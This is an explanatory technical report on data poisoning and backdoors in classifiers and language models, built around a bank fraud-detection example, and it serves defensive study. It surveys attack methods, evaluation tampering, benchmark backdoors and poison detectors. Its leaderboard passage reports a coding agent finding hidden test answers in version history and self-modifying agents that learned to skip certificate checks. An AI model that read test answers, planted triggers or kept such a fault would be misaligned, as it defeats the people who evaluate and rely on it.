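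Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, considered an attacker who can only change labels and wants one particular decision to go their way, such as a loan applicant who wants the model to approve the loan. They define the dataset's robustness r for that decision as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives the attacker's answer. In symbols,

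r = min over h with h(x_t) = y_t of the number of training examples with h(x_i) ≠ y_i

where x_t is the attacker's case, y_t the answer they want, and h a linear classifier. In one set of handwritten digits, changing two labels from "0" to "4" was enough for a particular 0.

Deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known method solves such problems efficiently for every large dataset, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof shows that a fast method for finding r would also quickly solve the vertex cover problem, a well-known hard problem of finding the fewest points in a network that touch every line.

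An inspector can still calculate lower and upper bounds on r. For the lower bound, Gupta and colleagues split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly, and add the results. The sum can't exceed r, because any set of label changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the attacker's case with the label the attacker wants, train a classifier, and count how many of the original examples it gets wrong. This count is an upper bound because changing those labels would make the classifier fit perfectly. On average, the upper bound took less than two minutes per case to compute and the lower bound less than four.

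Four of their 15 results show how wide the gap can be:

| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Success after changing the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Student essays (one of two versions) | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 22% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census records | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

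The lower bound was near zero for most of the datasets, which does not show that they are safe. The averages also hide large differences between cases. For the census records, the lower bound was zero for most cases but above 500 for 5% of them.

Changing as many labels as the upper bound specifies doesn't reliably produce the attacker's answer. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels identified by the bound and retrained, they got that answer only 17% of the time for the digits, because other classifiers fitted the new labels nearly as well. The definition of r can also overstate how many changes an attacker needs. It requires the classifier to fit every changed label, so r includes examples that an ordinary linear model would get wrong anyway. A real model that tolerates some training errors could give the attacker's answer after fewer than r changes, possibly none. The loss difference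 avoids this problem by subtracting the clean model's own loss.

The method may be most useful for finding labels to recheck. If the bank wrongly approves a payment, an investigator can go through the list of labels that comes with the upper bound, any of which could account for the decision. This is practical for ten labels but not for 2,500.

An inspector who fixes the training method can sometimes calculate exactly how many label changes a model can withstand. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient way to do this for infinitely wide neural networks. Earlier exact methods for neural networks could handle only a few hundred examples. When an infinitely wide network learns by minimising a regression loss, its output is a weighted sum of the training labels. With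 two classes, the inspector can therefore flip the most influential labels first and count how many flips change the prediction. The NP-completeness result still holds, because it covers every linear classifier that fits the labels and not just the one a known training method would produce. But real networks have finite width, and an attacker who can add records isn't limited to changing labels.

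### Testing whether a model uses a pattern

The easiest way to test whether a model relies on a pattern is to edit the pattern out of some inputs, as in UNMASK's last stage. This doesn't show what the model would have learned without the pattern, so a stronger test is to train a second model on data that lacks it.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, applied this method to GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. For each question, the dataset's developers masked a passage of a real document and had a language model write wrong alternatives, so the correct option is always original text and the wrong ones are machine-written. A model could learn to recognise original text and pick it without reasoning about the question.

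Xin first tested whether the difference was detectable by giving a classifier only five surface statistics for each option, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The classifier's AUC was 0.562, barely better than guessing, and only 0.416 for questions about computer code. In the ten code questions Xin examined, every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">", so the surface statistics were almost identical.

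For the second stage, Xin made a control version of the data by having every correct and incorrect option reworded. In code, only variable names, comments and layout changed, because a paraphrase might have fixed the deliberate mistake. Xin then trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original data and another on an equal amount of control data.

Both models answered test questions in which all options were reworded, and then the same questions with one wrong option restored to its unmodified form. A model that relied on the surface cue should do worse on the second set. The measure is

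gap = accuracy with all options reworded − accuracy with one wrong option restored

The gap was 0.021 for the model trained on the original data and 0.027 for the control. If the original data had taught the model to use the cue, its gap should have been larger than the control's. The model therefore did not measurably rely on the pattern, even though the pattern was detectable.

The experiment's design is worth copying, but its result is weak evidence that the pattern is harmless. Both models scored between 19% and 24% on the reworded questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had hardly learned the task. With 900 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, larger than the difference between the two gaps. Xin trained each model only once, for 60 steps, and says that longer training might give a different result.

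The bank could use the same design for the missing pence. It would train one model on the original payments and another on the same payments with the amounts rounded to whole pounds. It would then give both models pairs of test payments that differ only in the pence. If the original model's scores changed much more within the pairs than the second model's, the original model would be relying on the pence.

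### Whether sudden change means an attack

The five questions cover a dataset at one point in time, but the bank keeps adding payments, and a bias may appear between batches. According to the rule of thumb in the NSA guidance, slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. The rule is based on the idea that attackers often want quick and significant effects.

The guidance's own list of causes of drift weakens the rule. It includes a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would usually happen overnight, and a merger that changes how employees use a system. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats abrupt drift, in which one distribution replaces another at once, as one of the standard types. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while.

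Even if every attack were abrupt, most abrupt changes could still be harmless. Suppose software updates and new imports cause ten abrupt changes a year in the bank's data, and an attack causes one every ten years. Only one abrupt change in 101 would be an attack. To judge whether the speed of a change suggests an attack, an analyst needs to know how often harmless changes happen at that speed.

Slow attacks are the more dangerous exception, because the rule would lead the bank to dismiss them. Paladini and colleagues warn that poisoning can be so slow that performance drops visibly only after many fraudulent payments. When their simulated thieves had limited knowledge of the detector, it eventually caught 55% to 91% of the attacks. By then an attack could have lasted up to two months, and the average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the set-up. The payments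 came from a real bank, but the frauds were synthetic.

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack that keeps accuracy within a normal range while preparing the model for a final batch of data, which then breaks the model. The rule would identify this attack correctly, but only after the damage was done.

An attacker might instead make poison look like drift, or add it during a real change. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), a system that updates automatically can adapt to poison as if it were a new trend. Even a small amount of poison during a genuine change can slow the system's adaptation. Drift detection can also help the attacker choose what to poison. In the set-up Yang and colleagues studied, developers retrain on the files a detector ranks as most unlike the old data, so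 an attacker benefits from making poisoned files look new.

Drift monitoring may miss some attacks entirely. The 2026 framework distinguishes *virtual drift*, a change in the inputs, from *real drift*, a change in how inputs relate to labels. False labels on ordinary payments don't change the inputs, so the bank can detect them only by checking the labels, which may arrive weeks late. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, drift alarms showed no clear overlap with the examples whose labels the attacker had flipped.

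The rule is still a reasonable way to decide where to look first. After an abrupt change, the bank can check which supplier, software update or account changed on the same day. After a gradual change, it should check whether the change is limited to one source, or to a group where someone would benefit from errors. A general shift in spending before Christmas should appear in every processor's batches. If only one processor's gift-card payments change, the bank should investigate, even if the change was gradual.

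### Two cases for the fraud classifier

Suppose the million payments include 40,000 test payments that the bank's engineers make every night to check its systems. Only four are labeled "fraud", because an employee once misused a test card. The imbalance ratio is 9,999, compared with 499 for the whole dataset. The bank has compared its data with the card networks' reports and found that gift cards account for 3% of fraud generally but only 1% of the frauds in its own data. (All these figures are invented.) By size, the imbalance among test payments looks more serious than the shortage of gift card frauds.

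| Question | Test payments | Gift-card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider write to the data? | No; only a few engineers can make test payments, and a signed log records each one | Yes; the processor's staff can, and so can thieves whose payments go undetected |
| Would a few false examples matter? | Yes; one would be a quarter of the group's frauds in the training set | Yes; the group has a small loss difference, and a trial attack confirms it |
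| Does the model rely on the pattern? | Yes; scores rise when the bank removes the test marker | Yes; scores change with the type of merchant |
| Can an attacker produce matching inputs? | No; the bank's own system adds the marker | Yes; anyone with a stolen card can try to buy a gift card |
| Would normal evaluation miss the damage? | Yes; the test set has one such fraud at most | Yes; the test set has about three such frauds |

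The test payments are an ordinary imbalance, even though three of the answers are "yes", because an outsider can neither poison nor imitate them. The bank can leave them out of the training data, since the model doesn't need to judge them. But if a test card were stolen, the thief could make payments of the kind the model has learned to accept, and the bias would become exploitable without any poisoning. The bank also has to manage the risk from the engineers through access controls.

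The gift-card gap is exploitable, and it may already be harming the bank without a poisoning attack. To match the card networks' figure, the dataset would need 60 labelled gift-card frauds instead of 20. Some of the missing 40 may be in the dataset but labelled "legitimate" because nobody detected them. If all of them are, the training set contains about 28 falsely labelled gift-card frauds and only 14 correctly labelled ones. A thief could then poison the model further just by committing more gift-card frauds that go undetected.

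While it looks for a second source of genuine cases, the bank can fill some of the gap itself. Paladini and colleagues tested a defence that alters legitimate payments to resemble a careful thief's, keeps those the detector fails to flag, and adds them to the training data as frauds. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely, and otherwise usually reduced the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. One type of detector benefited less and sometimes did worse. False alarms also rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, so the bank would have to decide how many honest gift-card buyers it was willing to block. Paladini and colleagues also assume that the original training data is clean. The bank can't take that for granted here, so investigators should check the gift-card payments labelled "legitimate" before altering them.

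## Building validation and test sets that reveal an attack

In both cases above, the bank's normal evaluation would have missed the damage. An attacker can also attack the evaluation itself by altering the validation data so that the bank picks a worse model, or the test data so that it approves a bad one.

### Choosing a model on altered validation data

Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026), in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, tested how far an attacker can steer the choice of model by replacing validation examples with artificial ones. The attacker chooses a property for the winning model, such as being slow to run or bad at handling new data, then trains a generative network to produce examples on which candidate models without that property make large errors. The developer, as usual, picks the candidate with the lowest validation error, which is now the one the attacker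 wanted.

The results varied widely. When the attacker replaced the whole validation set, the developer of a handwritten-digit classifier chose a model whose loss on genuine data was 21 times that of the model they should have chosen. When the attacker tried to get a slow model chosen instead, the chosen model took nearly four times as long to run. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the loss rose by only 12% to 18%, and for spoken commands, the attack meant to slow the model led the developer to choose faster ones. *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives an average success rate of 75.42%, which hides these differences.

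The attacker can only steer the developer towards a model that the developer has already trained, so the worst outcome is that the developer picks the worst candidate. The developer can limit the damage by rejecting candidates that are too slow or too inaccurate before comparing the rest. It also helps to rank the best few again on data from another source, because a very different order would be a reason to inspect the validation set. This matters most when someone else supplies that set. Pajola and colleagues point out that hundreds of projects reuse the fixed splits on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, and that customers who pay a company to train a model often provide the validation data.

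### Splitting one contaminated pool

The bank shuffled a single pool to make its three sets, so any errors in the pool are in all of them. Suppose the 40 gift-card frauds missing from the bank's records are in the pool, labelled "legitimate". The test set then has about three gift-card frauds with the right label and six with the wrong one. A model that catches all nine is scored as catching three frauds and raising six false alarms, while a model that misses all nine is scored as making only three mistakes. The validation set has the same mixture, so the bank would choose the second model and the test results would support that choice, unless the bank counted a missed fraud as more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

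A random split also spreads a planted backdoor across the training and test sets. If 15% of the data goes into the test set, seven or eight of 50 payments with the attacker's order reference would land there, and a backdoored model's answers on them would all count as correct because they match the attacker's labels. The split can also leave a group out of the test set entirely. If the data contains 20 gift-card frauds, there is about a 4% chance (0.85²⁰) that the test set has none.

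Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the validation set, doesn't solve the problem. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) notes that the poison appears in both the training and validation data of every split. Splitting by date prevents a single bad batch from ending up in both sets, but an attacker who keeps sending false records will also contaminate the later data. Only evaluation data from a source that contributed nothing to the training set avoids sharing the training set's errors.

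### Leaked and tampered test data

Test data can also leak by accident. A leak gives the model test examples or their answers before the test, which inflates its score. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) notes that the inflation is the same whether or not the leak was intentional. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found an accidental leak while testing AI coding agents. The agents' working folder hid the test answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them in the folder's version history. The researchers fixed this by deleting the history.

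Leaked examples usually have correct labels, and the model does worse on new examples of the same kind, while tampered examples have labels or content that would benefit somebody. An inspector who finds a leak can remove the overlap and retest, but if the inspector finds tampering, everything else from the same source is suspect too.

Tampering with a test set can do much more harm if the set leaks into the training data, because the model then learns from the poisoned examples. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested this with benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare models. They relabelled some tweets about AI as negative in a benchmark for judging the sentiment of tweets. They then fine-tuned two small language models on this test set, as a developer might do by mistake or to get a better score. Both models scored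 almost 100% on the benchmark and labelled every new tweet about AI as negative in a separate set. On three benchmarks, backdoors planted this way worked at least 87% of the time.

A common precaution is to reword the test examples and then remove any that are still too similar to the originals. Even with this precaution, the attack worked at least 90% of the time. Rewording removed triggers made of rare strings or invisible characters, but kept those that were part of the topic or the format of the answers.

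The attack can also succeed when nobody has tampered with the test set. Wu and colleagues poisoned training datasets that a developer might adopt to improve a benchmark score. Scores on the unaltered benchmarks rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the backdoors worked at least 92% of the time. Most comparisons were with models that hadn't had this extra training, and 90% to 98% of the examples were clean, so the gain probably came from the clean examples, and the poison didn't cancel it. Each result comes from a single training run.

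Roesner and Kohno's main experiment shows that later clean testing may not expose a planted fault. They studied coding agents that rewrite their own instructions to score better on a benchmark. In the poisoned version, every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so only code that skipped the certificate check could pass. An agent called Hyperagents then skipped the check in all 60 of its solutions to ordinary tasks, compared with none after it had used the clean version. When the researchers continued to run another contaminated agent on clean tasks, it still skipped the check in 28 of 30 solutions, because those tasks didn't penalise this. A benchmark that did penalise it lowered the number to eight. Even a clean test set therefore has to include cases where the fault lowers the score. The attack doesn't work on every agent or with every fault. The researchers had to modify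 the second agent before the attack worked, and several other planted faults failed in early trials.

### Tuning with a trusted validation set

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested whether a small trusted validation set helps when the training data is poisoned. They trained models to tell apart two classes, such as the digits 0 and 8, using 5,000 training examples and a separate trusted set of 500 or 1,000 examples. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training examples to cause as many errors as possible. The attacker knew everything, including the contents of the trusted set, but couldn't change that set.

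The setting they tuned was the strength of regularisation, which discourages a model from having large parameters. In its most common form, training minimises

L(D, w) + (e^λ / 2) × ‖w‖²

where L is the ordinary loss on the training data D, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and λ sets how much they count. With a high λ, a few extreme examples can't shift the model's boundary as far, but the model may also fail to learn real patterns.

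Without regularisation, or with a λ chosen on clean data before the attack, errors rose sharply as the amount of poison increased. A high fixed λ limited the damage but made the model worse when there was no attack. Choosing λ on the trusted set while the training data was poisoned largely avoided both problems. The best λ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off. An earlier paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), therefore advises organisations with untrusted data to retune regularly. If the bank kept last year's settings, it would lose this protection.

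More trusted data didn't always help. With λ tuned on the trusted set, a smaller set led to fewer errors on the two simpler image sets but more on CIFAR-10. Smaller sets probably helped because the attacker used the same examples to design the poison. Poison designed on a small set overfits those examples and does less harm elsewhere, and a larger set removes this weakness. An attacker who can't read the trusted set doesn't gain from its size, which is a good argument for keeping it secret. The experiments covered only general degradation, so they don't show that tuning would protect a single group or prevent a backdoor.

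### Stopping training early

Developers also use the validation set to decide when to stop training. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues found that stopping early can reduce the effect of poison. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on data that included 100 negative texts mentioning James Bond, all labelled positive. After ten passes through the data, the model classified 92.8% of new negative texts with that name as positive. After two passes the figure was 21.4%, but validation accuracy was 4.5 points lower than after ten. Training for ten passes with a tenth of the learning rate reduced the figure to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

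Stopping training early works only if the model learns the poison more slowly than the rest of the data, and newer evidence suggests it often doesn't. After two passes through the poisoned data, Wu and colleagues' model already had a lower loss on nearly all the poisoned examples than on clean ones. They didn't measure the attack's success at that point, but stopping there probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. The amount of poison doesn't fully explain why Wan and colleagues got a different result, because their poisoning rate was about the same as the 2% in one of Wu and colleagues' datasets.

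Early stopping also has practical problems. Developers usually stop training when validation accuracy no longer improves, but Wan and colleagues' model was still improving after two passes, so a developer would have had to stop sooner than usual without knowing whether the data was poisoned. Stopping early may also leave the model worse at recognising genuine rare groups, since a model with only 14 examples of gift-card fraud probably learns them late. Early stopping is therefore a weak defence, and an attacker who controls the validation set could also influence when training stops, although none of these studies tested that.

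### How many examples each group needs

If a group makes up 0.5% of the test set and its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points (0.005 × 20). A drop that small is unlikely to prompt an investigation, so the bank has to measure the group's accuracy separately, with enough examples to tell a real fall from chance.

Suppose the bank compares two models, each on its own random sample from the group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each sample needs about

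n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

examples. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 70%, n is 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60. Smaller falls need many more:

| Fall in the group's accuracy | Group examples per model | Random test set needed if the group is 0.5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 17 | 3,400 |
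| 90% to 70% | 59 | 12,000 |
| 90% to 80% | 196 | 39,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 682 | 136,000 |

The bank's three gift-card frauds are far too few to reliably reveal a drop in the model's detection rate. A model that normally catches 90% of these frauds would catch all three 73% of the time, but one that had fallen to 70% would still catch all three 34% of the time. Since only 20 payments in a million are known gift-card frauds, the bank would need a random test set of 3 million payments to get 60 of them. Collecting these cases deliberately makes more sense, as long as the bank reports the group's result separately and weights the group by its real share of payments when calculating overall accuracy.

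Running the old and new models on the same examples can reduce the number of examples needed. If the new model fails on some cases the old one got right and gets none right that the old one missed, about 40 examples are enough to detect the same fall. This requires an old model that the bank trusts. Checking 100 groups raises the number needed from 60 to about 140 per group, because of the correction for multiple tests.

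A backdoor affects inputs that contain its trigger, so those inputs need to be counted separately. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) used ordinary words as triggers. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, only about 20 of roughly 1,060 validation examples contained the chosen word. If the model got all of them wrong, accuracy would fall by at most two points. In a fashion dataset, about 8% of the examples contained the trigger word, so a developer might well have noticed the drop in accuracy. The study removed examples containing the trigger word before measuring accuracy on clean data, so its figures don't show how visible the attack would be in normal validation.

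### Assembling a clean reference set

A clean reference set can serve as trusted validation or test data, and many detectors of poisoned examples also depend on one. These detectors are commonly designed for use with 100 or 1,000 clean examples. A random sample from the training pool may contain poisoned examples. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, a sample of 100 is entirely clean only 37% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost never is.

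In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found that putting one poisoned picture into a reference set of 100 cut the share of poison that one detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. Checking by eye doesn't guarantee a clean set. According to *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the 48 professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed over 86% of poisoned pictures whose labels were still correct, though they were much better at spotting false labels. Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic method that looks for a subset of the data such that a model trained on it does badly on the rest. The method selected entirely clean sets under many of the attacks they tried, but rare genuine groups also differ from the rest of the data, so it might leave out the cases the bank most needs.

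A safer way is to build the set separately:

1. *Use an independent source.* The examples and their labels should come from people and systems that don't supply the training data. For gift-card fraud, the bank could ask another processor or the card networks for cases, then have two investigators label each one without seeing the other's answer.
2. *Restrict access.* Hashes and access records can show whether someone has changed the set. The bank should also limit who can read it, since an attacker can use its contents to design poison. Somebody independent of the developers still needs access to check for errors.
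3. *State the coverage of each group.* Han and colleagues found that, for their detector, the spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. The bank should list how many examples each group has and the smallest fall it could detect, and mark groups with too few as untested.
4. *Check for duplicates across all the sets.* Exact copies are easy to find, but the bank should also look for near copies and for payments from the same card or customer. Reworded text can pass a check for overlapping words, so a record of what each example was made from is more reliable.
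5. *Add suspected triggers to ordinary inputs.* This tests for behaviour that the collected examples may never set off.

Wan and colleagues' evaluation is a good example of the last step. In a second attack, they made a language model produce nonsense whenever a chosen name appeared. On normal test inputs, the poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly better than an unpoisoned model's 46.2. When they inserted the name into the same inputs, both models' scores fell because swapping names makes some of the original answers wrong, but the poisoned model's score fell much further. They needed the unpoisoned model to tell how much of the fall was due to the poison. A developer without an unpoisoned model can insert an unrelated name as a control.

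The bank could take 60 confirmed frauds and make copies with each suspicious feature from its earlier search, such as a particular order reference or an amount with odd pence. If the model rejects the originals but accepts many of the copies, the feature works as a trigger, whether or not anyone planted it. Strong triggers show up within a few tries. A weak trigger, such as one with OLMo 2's 7.63% rate of harmful answers, needs about 38 independent tries for a 95% chance of showing up at least once. The method can't find a trigger nobody suspects. Group test sets can also miss an attack on a single case, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, leaves no trace in the overall distribution. The bank should therefore add any individual cases that someone would have a strong reason to target.

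For the groups on its list, the bank's present test set compares with the 60-example target as follows:

| Group | In the present test set | Still needed | Where to get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frauds | 300 | None, but the labels need rechecking | The bank's own records |
| Frauds sent by the processor | 24 | 36 | Later batches, checked against customers' accounts |
| Gift-card frauds | 3 | 57 | Another processor or the card networks |

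The model can't learn from any gift-card fraud that goes into the reference set. If the bank finds only 40 new cases, it might keep 17 for testing and train on the other 23. It could then detect a fall from 90% to 50%, but would probably miss a fall to 70%, and it should state this in the test report.

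## Screening a dataset for poisoned examples

The bank can use a clean reference set to find out that a model misbehaves, but not which of its 700,000 training payments are responsible. Detectors of poisoned examples are meant to pick out those records. Most of them need a trained model, so the bank would train a trial model on the suspect data, use it to flag records, and train the final model on the rest. A detector is judged by its *detection rate*, the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its *false alarm rate*, the share of clean examples it flags.

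Since a planted trigger can look just like a natural feature, every detector relies on some assumed difference between poisoned and clean examples.

### Outliers in the internal representation

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assumed that training amplifies a trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Poisoned and clean examples with the same label should then lie apart in the model's internal representation, even if their pixels look alike. The method has five steps:

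1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the representation R(x_i) of every example and subtract the average, R̂.
3. Find v, the direction in which these differences vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples under each label and train a new model on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures among the 5,000 in a class made a model misclassify about 90% of pictures with the trigger. The screening method often removed all the poisoned pictures, and the retrained model did almost as well as one that had never been poisoned.

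Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two μ are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. If the bank had 50 frauds labelled "legitimate" among its 698,600 legitimate payments, they would have to be about 290σ apart. The method can succeed with less separation than this, but a little poison in a very large class is clearly hard to see.

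The developer also has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples. The method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, since any class might be the poisoned one. If the bank guessed 50, it would lose 75 legitimate payments, which hardly matters, and 75 of its 1,400 frauds. The 14 gift-card frauds could easily be among them, because they are unusual too.

Poisoned examples are not always separated from clean ones in a model's representation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested a detector on poisoned pictures that stayed close to clean ones. The researchers gave the detector the identity of the poisoned class and let it select 135 pictures from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned pictures, and in the best case it found almost half.

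Activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced, relies on a similar assumption. If an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit", the model arrives at that label by a different route than it does for real speed limit signs. The difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer. The developer compresses these activations to a few dimensions and splits the examples under each label into two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three:

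- *Size.* In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while more than 99% of the poison ended up in a separate, smaller cluster.
- *Separation.* A silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. They found that a score above 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poison.
- *Retraining.* The developer trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If more examples get some other label than get their own, the cluster is probably poisoned.

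A rare but genuine group could fail all three tests. The gift-card frauds make up 1% of the bank's frauds and may form a small, distinct cluster. A model trained without them would probably classify them as legitimate. Chen and colleagues report good results on classes with several subgroups, but a subgroup of 14 examples is a harder case.

Silhouette scores can also raise false alarms in ordinary data. Tao and colleagues used them to try to detect inputs containing natural triggers, but the scores for sets of clean pictures overlapped with those for sets that included such inputs, and many of the clean sets had some of the highest scores.

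### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, criticise detectors that train a model in the usual way and then rely on the poisoned examples to stand out. They may not if there are few of them, or if the attacker designed them to blend in. Qi, Xie and colleagues propose training that model so that it can learn little except the backdoor.

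The developer takes a small clean set, between 250 and 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, and gives the images random labels. The model then trains on this set and the suspect data together, with much more weight on the randomly labeled images. The random labels keep the model from linking ordinary features to the right labels, so it can no longer predict the labels of most clean examples. But the clean set doesn't contain the trigger, so the model still links the trigger to its label. Any example in the suspect data is suspicious if the model still predicts the label it was given.

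This method assumes that the trigger is enough to predict the label without ordinary features, and that the clean set contains no poisoned examples. Qi and colleagues tested it against 14 attacks on three image datasets and one malware dataset, and report that it outperformed 14 other defences.

### Removing examples with the strongest feature

To find the strongest feature, which they assume is the planted trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. They train many models on random subsets S′ of the data and fit weights w so that

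f(z; S′) ≈ the sum of w(z, i) over all examples i in S′.

The weight w(z, i) is the estimated effect of including example i in the training set on the model's output for example z. Training on one poisoned picture with a red square makes the model more confident about the others, so the detector looks for a group of examples with unusually large weights between its members. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so the detector starts with a random group and swaps members as long as the total weight within the group increases. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Examples that often end up in the final groups get high scores, and the developer removes the top 10%.

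In one attack on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model correctly classified only 19.9% of pictures with the trigger. Accuracy on these pictures was 19.7% after activation clustering, 31.0% after spectral signatures, and 85.1% after removing the strongest feature, about the same as on clean pictures. Across eight attacks, removing the strongest feature gave an accuracy of at least 83% on pictures with the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

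The method requires too much computation for most developers, because each experiment involved training 100,000 models. It could also mistake examples from rare groups for poisoned ones. A few photographs of a rare dog breed strongly support each other, as poisoned examples do, and Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method only on balanced data.

All these detectors were built to detect backdoors. If an attacker adds gift-card frauds labelled "legitimate" without a trigger, the detectors may find no separate feature, and having an investigator recheck the labels is a more direct defence.

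### How detectors fail on imbalanced data

Lin and colleagues, whose experiments showed that imbalance can make backdoors easier to plant, also measured what it does to detectors. On handwritten digits, with the rarer digits relabelled as the most common one, they got these results:

| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering: detection | Activation clustering: false alarms | SCALE-UP: detection | SCALE-UP: false alarms |
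|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 10.4% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 8.9% | 100.0% | 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.8% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, which tends to happen when the image contains a trigger. At a ratio of 100, it still found all the poisoned examples, but only because it flagged nearly everything. At 200, both detectors flagged almost nothing, so a developer who saw only the number of flags would have thought the data was clean.

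On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues compared more detectors. These are the results for a simple pattern used as the trigger:

| Detector | Detection, ratio 2 | False alarms, ratio 2 | Detection, ratio 100 | False alarms, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 5.3% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1% | 16.1% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Confusion training | 75.1% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
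| IBD-PSC | 95.3% | 6.8% | 85.4% | 12.0% |
| Lin and colleagues' detector | 96.7% | 3.2% | 100.0% | 9.2% |

At a ratio of 100, confusion training flagged 14% of the clean pictures and none of the poisoned ones. Lin and colleagues argue that many detectors fail this way because they depend on statistics for a whole class or dataset. Common classes dominate these statistics, and rare classes have too few examples for reliable estimates. The performance of IBD-PSC, a 2024 method that scales a model's parameters and checks one input at a time, fell much less. The comparison may favor the new detector because Lin and colleagues ran the older ones with their recommended settings and didn't tune them for imbalance.

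### Testing each example with noise

Lin and colleagues' own detector, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), also checks examples one at a time. It relies on attackers wanting triggers that work reliably. Adding random noise should therefore hardly change a model's prediction for a poisoned picture, but should change it more for a clean one.

The developer trains a trial model on the suspect data, adds noise to each example J times, and calculates

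score(x) = (1/J) × Σ_j max over classes k of |p_k(x) − p_k(x + e_j)|

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k and e_j is the noise added the j-th time. In words, the score is the largest change in any class's probability, averaged over the J noisy copies. Three copies were enough in their experiments. A low score is suspicious.

The detector sets its threshold using scores from a clean reference set. With 100 clean examples and a chosen error rate α of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score, and the detector flags every example that scores at or below it. The threshold therefore varies with the model. It was around 0.5 on balanced data but only about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200, so no fixed threshold would have worked for both.

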